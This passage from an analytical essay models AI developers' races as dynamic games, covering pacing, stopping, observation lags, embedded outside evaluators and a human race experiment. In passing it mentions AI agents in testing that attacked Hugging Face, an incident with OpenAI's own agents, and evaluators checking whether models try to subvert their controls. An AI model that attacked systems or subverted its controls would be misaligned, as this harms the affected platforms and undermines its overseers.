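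This result depends on the newcomer being certain what its rival would do. If it doubted the established firm's costs or aims, it would learn something from the estimate and adjust to it. The result is better as a warning about models than as a prediction that noisy observation is worthless. When a modeller assumes that rivals see each other perfectly, that assumption may produce the whole strategic effect.

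Rivals may also be unequally informed, as the firms are in the game of capital accumulation by Feichtinger and colleagues. In the arms model, suppose B can watch A and adjust, while A has to fix its purchases without seeing B's. Only A then has a strategic reason to hold back. The long-run results, again with the illustrative numbers, are:

| Who can watch and react | A's weapons | B's weapons | A's yearly payoff | B's yearly payoff |
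|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.0 | 10.0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Only B | 7.2 | 7.9 | −0.41 | −0.19 |
| Both | 6.7 | 6.7 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

A ends up behind but is better off than if neither could watch. It would gain by letting B see its arsenal, even if B showed nothing in return. B does slightly better when it alone can watch, so it has no reason of its own to let A watch too.

A firm that builds factories benefits when its rival can see them, because only visible capacity can make a rival build less. So whether an AI developer should want to be watched again depends on whether its rival would respond to an expansion by speeding up or cutting back.

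### A lag that is short enough for pacing

When B sees everything A does, but only after a delay, its reaction loses force gradually. Suppose that in the arms model B notices an extra weapon L years after A buys it and from then on responds as before, with a reaction coefficient of 0.1. When the countries are level, that weapon is worth

1 − ⅓ × e^(−0.2L)

to A. With no delay this is 0.67, the Markov value. It is 0.78 after a delay of two years and 0.88 after five, and it approaches the open-loop value of 1 as the delay grows. (In a full equilibrium B's rule would change as well, so these figures show only the direction.)

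Fudenberg and Koh work out the full effect of a lag on pacing. In this version of their model, a system a firm develops internally becomes public only after a fixed lag L. Until then, the system earns nothing and creates no risk. Each firm knows its own progress but sees its rival's only on release. Each firm paces until it discovers that its rival has departed from pacing, and races from then on.

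This strategy uses memory, so it isn't Markov, and Fudenberg and Koh look for Nash equilibria rather than Markov perfect ones. But they show that racing is still worthwhile for a firm that has discovered a breakaway, whatever its rival may have secretly developed since.

To find the longest lag that sustains pacing, we use the numbers from the pacing example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and a constant hazard of 0.9). Suppose A starts racing in secret. We measure A's payoff from the moment its faster progress reaches the market, relative to its profit at that moment.

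For the next L units of time, B still releases systems that date from before it noticed anything, so they improve only at the pacing speed. A's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, while B's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.5. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard rate of 0.9, A's expected discounted profit changes at a rate of 2 − 0.5 − 3 − 0.9 = −2.4.

After that, B's faster systems reach the market too. A's profit now grows at only 2 − 1 = 1, and its expected discounted profit falls at a rate of 2.9. Adding the two phases gives

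value of racing in secret = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) ÷ 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) ÷ 2.9

Pacing is worth 0.400. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so

L = −ln(0.232) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.61

Pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 of the model's time units.

| Lag | Value of racing in secret | Can the firms pace? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | Just |
| 1 | 0.410 | No |
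| B never finds out | 0.417 | No |

The first value is what A gets when both firms race from the start. The last value is what A gets by racing against a rival that has committed to pacing. A long lag therefore has much the same effect as an open-loop plan, even though neither firm is committed to a plan. B can start racing at any time, but with a lag of 0.61, A builds a lead of about 0.3 units of capability before B notices. Both firms then develop at full speed, so A keeps its lead.

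A firm that can't see its rival resembles a firm bound by contract only in that neither can react to what the rival does. The unbound firm can still change course when its own research goes badly or when it learns that safety is harder than it thought.

The longest lag at which pacing is sustainable rises steeply with the hazard, from 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 to 1.50 at 0.99. Consistent with the two earlier cutoffs, pacing is sustainable at every lag when the hazard is 1 or more and at no lag when it is below 0.5. Joint racing remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag and hazard, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

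Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow it. In the example, this would help firms facing a hazard between 0.5 and 1. A firm would have to let the evaluator tell the firm's rivals what it saw, or at least confirm to them that the firm was still pacing.

Assuming that unreleased systems are harmless may make secret racing look more attractive than it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If the hazard of 0.9 began as soon as A started racing in secret, but its profits still came later, racing would never be worth more than 0.345, measured from the day A began, and pacing would beat it at any lag. But firms may also gain from a system before they release it. If an unreleased model sped up A's own research beyond the top speed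 Fudenberg and Koh allow, A could build a larger lead before B noticed.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, firms choose when to stop permanently instead of choosing their pace. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop. The hazard depends on the leading firm's progress and ends once both have stopped, because in this model, unlike the pacing model, only development is dangerous.

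To find out how far the race can go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. This belief makes continuing look more profitable than it is. The firm continues until the proportional increase in profit from its own progress no longer exceeds the hazard. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, no subgame perfect equilibrium takes the technology past this point.

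This is because either firm can end the race at this point. If A stops, B sees that A's technology is now frozen. B then has nothing to gain from continuing, so it stops too. Since A knows this, it won't continue into a range where both would be better off stopping. A's stop is irreversible, so it commits A, but it leads B to stop only because B sees it.

The bound still leaves a risk of disaster, and it is higher than the level the firms would choose together. Suppose profits have the same form as before, with α = 2 and β = 1, and the hazard is four times the leading firm's technology. A firm's profit rises by 2 per unit of its own technology, so the bound is where the hazard reaches 2, at a technology level of 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh also give a lower bound, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had no technology. With this profit formula the two bounds are the same, so every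 equilibrium ends at 0.5, with a 39 percent chance of disaster along the way. If the firms decided together, they would count the harm each does to the other and stop at 0.25, with a 12 percent chance of disaster.

Watching each other can't get both firms to stop at 0.25. If A stopped there, B would see it and continue alone to 0.5, because B's profit would still be growing faster than the risk. Observation lets firms coordinate a stop only when each wants to stop if the other does.

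Slow detection can undo even that coordination. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm learn of its rival's stop after a random delay. When the average delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

An example with a constant hazard of 2.5 and a discount rate of 3 shows why. The hazard exceeds 2 from the start, so firms that immediately see when the other stops never begin to race. Suppose instead that A expects B to race until it learns that A has stopped. If A also races, its payoff is 0.222 times its current profit. If A stops, the danger continues until B finds out, and A falls behind in the meantime. With an average delay of 0.1 time units, stopping gives A 0.263 times its current profit, so A stops. With a delay of 0.5, stopping gives only 0.196, so A keeps racing. A is indifferent at an average delay of 0.25. With longer delays, it is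 an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, although each would get 0.333 if both stopped immediately.

With faster but still imperfect detection, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. But each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, so both may keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under a condition on payoffs late in the race, the technology exceeds the earlier bound by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

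They then take a case in which rational firms would want to stop at once if their rivals did, and suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh find that this equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still. With better monitoring, a firm loses less by continuing to race until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. In the constant-hazard example, if the rival has already stopped, waiting for confirmation lowers a firm's payoff by 0.022 when the average detection delay is 0.25, but by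 only 0.007 when it is 0.05. If the rival never stops, a firm that waits gets 0.222, while one that stops on trust gets 0.154.

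## Which solution concept fits AI developers

A Markov perfect equilibrium describes AI developers accurately only if they can see their rivals' stocks, can revise their own plans in time and can't commit to later choices. They must also base their decisions only on current stocks and foresee how their rivals will react. Real developers meet some of these conditions for some decisions.

When a condition fails, whether open-loop equilibrium is the better model depends on which condition it is. A developer that can't see its rival, or can't change its own plans, behaves much as if it had committed to a path. But a developer that punishes a rival for breaking a promise reacts to more than the stocks, so its behavior is further from open-loop play than Markov perfect play is.

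A developer that reacts to its rival without foreseeing the rival's reaction fits neither concept. In the arms model, two countries that behaved this way would follow the replanning formula, invest 1 whenever their stocks were equal, and end up with 10 weapons each. An open-loop model would predict that number correctly, even though neither country had committed to a plan.

### What developers can see of each other

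Once a developer releases a model, its rivals can test it like any other customer, but they can't test what the developer has built and not released. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR on this gap between deployed and internal capabilities, which is why they add an observation lag to their model.

Outside testers have often had the same restricted view. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, argues that tests at this stage could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

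Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader who keeps its research gains secret gives up profits, because it can probably hide them only if it isn't turning them into products. But this is a weak deterrent to secrecy if the most valuable use of a new system is to speed up the developer's own research. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to develop models significantly faster. A company can benefit in this way without showing customers anything.

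In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began with METR in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material.

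OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations with narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

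A model of the race depends on how much of this reaches a rival. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A competitor would need this kind of information to estimate how fast Anthropic is moving. According to Reuters, even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Rivals will therefore probably learn more from the evaluators' reports about a company's risks and safeguards than about its stock of capability.

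METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other was still pacing. But the companies describe its job as assessing risks, alignment and monitoring, which it can do without telling either company whether the other is pacing.

Data centres are much easier to observe. They are large, need building permits and power lines, and take a long time to build. Since 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, has used satellite images and permits to estimate the capacity of the largest ones. A rival can therefore see much of this stock before it is in use. It can less easily see what the chips are being used for or, if a cloud company owns the building, which developer will use them.

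### Contracts, pauses and pledges

Some computing contracts last for years. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year agreement worth $38 billion. A developer with several such contracts can't easily cut its capacity when a rival does something unexpected.

A long contract looks like open-loop behavior, but it also fits easily into a Markov model if the stock includes capacity on order. The Markov assumption then applies only to contracts the developer hasn't signed yet. A rival that can see the contract can respond to it. An open-loop model would fit a developer that had already settled all its future contracts, whatever its rivals might do.

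Fast growth makes this less likely. In Gan's model, computing capacity doubles every six months, so a contract that covers all of a developer's needs today would cover only a quarter of them a year later. The developer may already have ordered some of the rest.

A contract for computing also doesn't commit the developer to a particular use, since the same chips can train a larger model, run safety tests or serve customers. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and Anthropic postponed a training run, neither had to wait for a contract to expire.

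A promise binds a developer less than a contract does. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. By November, according to Boise State Public Radio, the actual terms had disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

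Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI may still keep the broader promise, but the episode gives modellers a reason not to assume that a public pledge fixes a developer's later choices.

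Evaluators could make some pledges more binding. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research explain the limits on Apollo's work. If a company withdrew access, outsiders would probably notice, and the company would then face a penalty for changing course. Caruana and Einav model this kind of partial commitment.

### When a changed plan is a reaction

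The pauses show that developers can revise their plans, but not that they do so in response to rivals. OpenAI paused training after an incident with its own agents, and Anthropic gave safety as its reason for the delay. A company with no competitors might have done the same.

Two developers that change course together may also be responding to the same news. Suppose both countries in the arms model have committed to investing 1 a year, and the value of a small lead, θ₃, then rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If they make new open-loop plans, each invests 1.5. An observer might conclude that they were matching each other's increases, although each still treats the other's spending as fixed.

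To identify a reaction, a researcher needs something that changes one developer's stock without directly affecting the other. If a fire delayed A's data centre and B then changed its orders, that change would be better evidence of B's reaction coefficient than any number of joint announcements. But the fire might also affect B directly, for example by freeing chips that A had reserved.

The pledge on evaluators is a clearer case. According to Mowshowitz, Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, so one company's move towards more oversight led another to promise more oversight too. But Altman was responding to an announcement, and a Markov strategy in a model of capability and safety could not produce that response unless a reputation for openness counts as one of the stocks.

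Companies have also written reactions to rivals into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

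Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, which allowed the company to reduce its required protections if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. Both policies are voluntary, so either company can rewrite its own.

These clauses resemble Markov strategies because they depend on what a rival has built and how well it is protected, not on how the rival built it. They also suggest the sign of the reaction, since they allow the company to weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weak. A developer that cares about a shared disaster would then have another reason to keep its safeguards strong, because weakening them could lead its rival to do the same.

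But a company might not use a clause that permits it to respond. The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival also limits the response. If both companies observed such a condition, they couldn't repeatedly undercut each other.

### How people behave in a simple race

An experiment can remove much of this uncertainty by controlling what the players see and when they can choose. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two researchers recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 of them completed the study. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

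In every round, both players chose between safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A player who won or tied could lose all their points from the race, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. Players could see their rival's previous choice, progress, points and accumulated risk, and they couldn't commit to anything in advance. They therefore had the information and the freedom to revise their choices that Markov play requires, but they didn't have to respond only to current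 stocks.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Unsafe choices appear to have been more common in that version, based on the signs of the estimates and all of the text except one caption, which gives the opposite result.

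The results on how players responded to each other come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. A rival's last choice was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. For a player who had just chosen safely and was in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. In the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the evidence for any effect was weaker (p = 0.057).

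The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This estimate is just significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis includes the player's first-round choice, and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113).

After a round in which both players had been unsafe, the same estimates imply that each step of lead instead raises the odds of another unsafe choice by about 23 percent. This may be because some people are more inclined to be unsafe. Since unsafe choices move a player ahead, those people would tend to be in the lead and also to make more unsafe choices.

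The players apparently responded to their rival's last choice, which a strict Markov strategy would ignore. The stocks in this game are the gap between the players and the risk each has accumulated. Once a player knows these and the round number, the rival's last choice has no further effect on what either can earn. The players' apparent response to it also counts against the idea that they followed schedules fixed at the start.

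This test is imperfect because the analysis includes the gap but not each player's accumulated risk. A rival's last choice may partly reflect that rival's accumulated risk. The researchers also warn that their estimates are not causal, since each choice depends on everything both players did before. A better test would compare pairs that had reached the same gap and the same accumulated risks through different sequences of choices.

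To explain their results, the researchers simulated a population that used four strategies. One was always safe, one was always unsafe, and the other two started safe or unsafe and then copied the rival's last move. The simulation reproduced the general pattern across risk levels, but in the version that fitted best, the simulated players responded only weakly to differences in earnings. A player comparing their own strategy with one that earned 30 more points would switch to it only 57 percent of the time. A model this noisy can match the data without explaining much about why people made their choices.

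The experiment also leaves out the shared catastrophe in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's earnings, so choosing safely did not protect the rival. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary commercial risks than about such a catastrophe.

*The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) reports another laboratory study, which is closer to the models of shared safety knowledge. Groups in the study built up a stock that benefited all their members. As the Markov equilibria predicted, they built it too slowly and ended up with too little, but they still built more than predicted. The researchers also found some evidence that people's choices depended on past conduct as well as the current stock. A Markov model can therefore correctly predict the direction of a problem but exaggerate its size.

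Neither experiment shows whether real developers foresee how rivals will react. Fudenberg and Koh describe a common worry that if one firm slows down, its rival will press ahead. A firm that reasons this way treats its rival's plan as fixed, as in an open-loop equilibrium. A leader who publicly proposes pacing presumably hopes that rivals will respond by showing restraint too. Both beliefs evidently exist in the industry, and a model in which everyone correctly predicts everyone else's response assumes away this disagreement.

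### Rivals that remember

The most obvious objection to Markov strategies is that people and governments remember who broke a promise. According to *Falling Behind*'s survey of earlier work, people who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma mostly use rules similar to tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, its critics compared the terms with what Altman had promised two months earlier.

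Stafford and Trager object that Fearon looks only for Markov perfect equilibria in his arms race model, so its states can't keep an agreement by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. They argue that such self-enforcing agreements were essential in past rivalries, so they allow threats in their own model.

They also accept that Fearon's approach is valuable for finding out what affects the players' incentives. This is the best defence of Markov strategies in models of AI, because they provide a benchmark without punishments. If two developers would pace even when neither remembers what the other did, their restraint doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry out a threat. If they would race, the modeller knows how much an agreement would have to change their behaviour.

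Memory may also make no difference. Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which firms that start level at the safety threshold race forever in every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those with threats. The hazard must be below the lower cutoff for pacing, and the firms must be impatient enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the hazard must sum to more than 5. At a hazard of 0.4, the discount rate would have to exceed 4.6, or 46 percent a year if a unit of time is ten years. The firms in the pacing example discount at 30 percent a year, so this theorem doesn't rule out that they could use memory to cooperate.

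The benchmark becomes misleading if a modeller presents it as a forecast. A finding that monitoring reduces investment in a Markov equilibrium does not show how firms would behave if they used the same monitoring to enforce a deal. They might reduce investment much further, or they might take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, as patient firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and increase the danger.

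A model can include a little memory as a stock, such as a reputation for each developer that falls when it breaks a pledge and recovers slowly afterwards. Markov strategies can depend on reputation only if it affects payoffs, for example because customers or regulators care about it. If reputation affects only the other players' willingness to punish, the modeller has reintroduced the punishments that the Markov restriction rules out.

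### Decision by decision

The conditions for Markov play hold better for some of a developer's decisions than for others. The table gives a judgement for each decision, based on what rivals can see and how quickly the developer can change course.

| Decision | What rivals can see | How quickly a developer can change course | Best starting point for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Buildings and power supply, often well before completion | Slowly for existing orders, at any time for new ones | Markov, with capacity on order as part of the stock |
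| Training runs | Little before release, unless the developer announces something | Within weeks | Regular replanning, with an observation lag |
| Release | Whatever users can test, immediately | Up to the last moment | Markov |
| Safety testing | Published results, policies and pledges | Within weeks or months | Markov with separate stocks of capability and safety, compared with strategies that use memory |
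| Hidden internal research | Almost nothing | Within days | Open-loop towards rivals, but responsive to the developer's own results |

For data centres, the argument for a Markov model is strong, but it is uncertain whether a firm would respond to a rival's capacity by building more or less. The model also needs the right players. If a cloud company builds for several AI developers, its spending reflects its forecast of the whole market, and a model with two developers that each build their own data centres would attribute the reaction to the wrong firm.

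Training runs are hard to classify because a developer can stop one quickly but its rivals can't see much of it. Suppose two labs each release a model every six months and learn nothing about each other in between. Each can change its own plans at any time but can respond to the other only twice a year, so in the race they are in effect committed for six months at a time. A public announcement, like Anthropic's delay, can let rivals respond sooner if they believe it.

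Release decisions fit the Markov assumptions best. Everyone sees a release immediately, and a rival with a finished model can respond within days. A release also commits a developer in a way a pledge does not, because the developer usually can't undo its effects. The main strategic choice is when to release, so Tan's model of preemption may be a better guide than one in which firms choose how much to invest.

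Memory matters most in decisions about safety testing. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a test, so developers have to rely on each other's promises and on whether earlier promises were kept. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and at first sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. A rival trying to judge whether a company's safeguards are real would have good reason to consider how the company treated evaluators in the past. In a Markov model, this history matters only if it changes what the rival believes about the company's costs, aims or present safeguards.

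An open-loop equilibrium suits hidden research in one respect, because developers can't respond to research they can't see. But in the model, each developer's plan must still depend on its own discoveries and not on anything its rival does in secret.

Leaks would shorten the lag. Employees change jobs, suppliers talk, and evaluators publish reports. If these sources gave rivals a reasonable idea of a company's internal progress, a Markov model with a short lag would again be the better choice.

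A model with a single kind of investment, called "AI development", combines all these decisions, but separating them would add little complexity. Each lab could choose its data-centre orders once a year, after seeing its rival's orders, and choose each month how to divide its existing capacity between capability and safety. The yearly choice would be public, while the monthly one would stay hidden until the next release.

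### States as players

Fudenberg and Koh interpret their players as profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Several of the judgements above would change if the players were states.

A state can directly affect its rival's stock. Stafford and Trager list export controls on technology and data, limits on academic collaboration and, in a country like the United States, the power to nationalise a technology important to its security. If A builds more, B can try to slow A down without changing its own investment. The reaction coefficient measures only B's investment, so it would be zero even though B had reacted strongly.

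States may also sabotage each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual sabotage. In Root's account, repeating the game makes competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries.

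Sabotage can reduce the incentive to build. The first data-centre extension in the earlier example costs 10 and earns 12. If building it creates a 20 percent chance that a rival will destroy it immediately, its expected earnings fall to 9.6, so A will not build it. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats of this kind. But a state might respond to such a threat by building faster or in secret, which would make the rival less informed and the threat less reliable.

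Memory matters more between states because no court can enforce their agreements. Stafford and Trager's main example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped keep this number low.

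States' difficulty in committing to later choices also affects what they can agree on. Suppose a leading state offers to pay a laggard every year to stay out of a technology race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to resume racing, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Stafford and Trager prefer an exchange of knowledge because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

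A Markov model is therefore a useful first step for states, but it is less informative on its own than it is for firms. The modeller should also solve for equilibria with threats and let each state interfere with the other's progress. Treating a state as a large firm would be a mistake, because a government may control some of its developers closely and others hardly at all. Stafford and Trager note that ties between the state and the technology sector are already tight in China.

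### What to report when the fit is uncertain

A modeller who can't tell which concept fits should solve the model both ways. The two solutions may agree on the question that matters. In the pacing example, they agree at low and high hazards, but between the two cutoffs the answer depends on whether the firms can react. Readers need to know whether a result depends on the choice of concept.

Even when the solutions differ, they may be close enough to be useful. In the example of shared safety knowledge, the best subsidy was half the marginal cost under one concept and two thirds under the other, so a subsidy of 60 percent would not be far off under either. Because other Markov equilibria may exist, the modeller should also explain how they chose the one they report.

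Modellers should report the sign of the reaction alongside the result, as well as the stocks at which they calculated it. For example, the statement that "observation reduces investment" is incomplete unless they add that rivals in this model build more when they see others build. If the evidence doesn't settle the sign, modellers can change the payoffs so that rivals cut back instead and show whether the conclusion still holds.

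The modeller should also separately list the delays in noticing, replanning and building, and compare each with the speed of the race. In the arms model, if B takes six months to notice A's extra weapon, the value of that weapon moves only 10 percent of the way from the Markov result to the open-loop one. If everything else in the model happened ten times as fast, the same six-month delay would move it 63 percent of the way.
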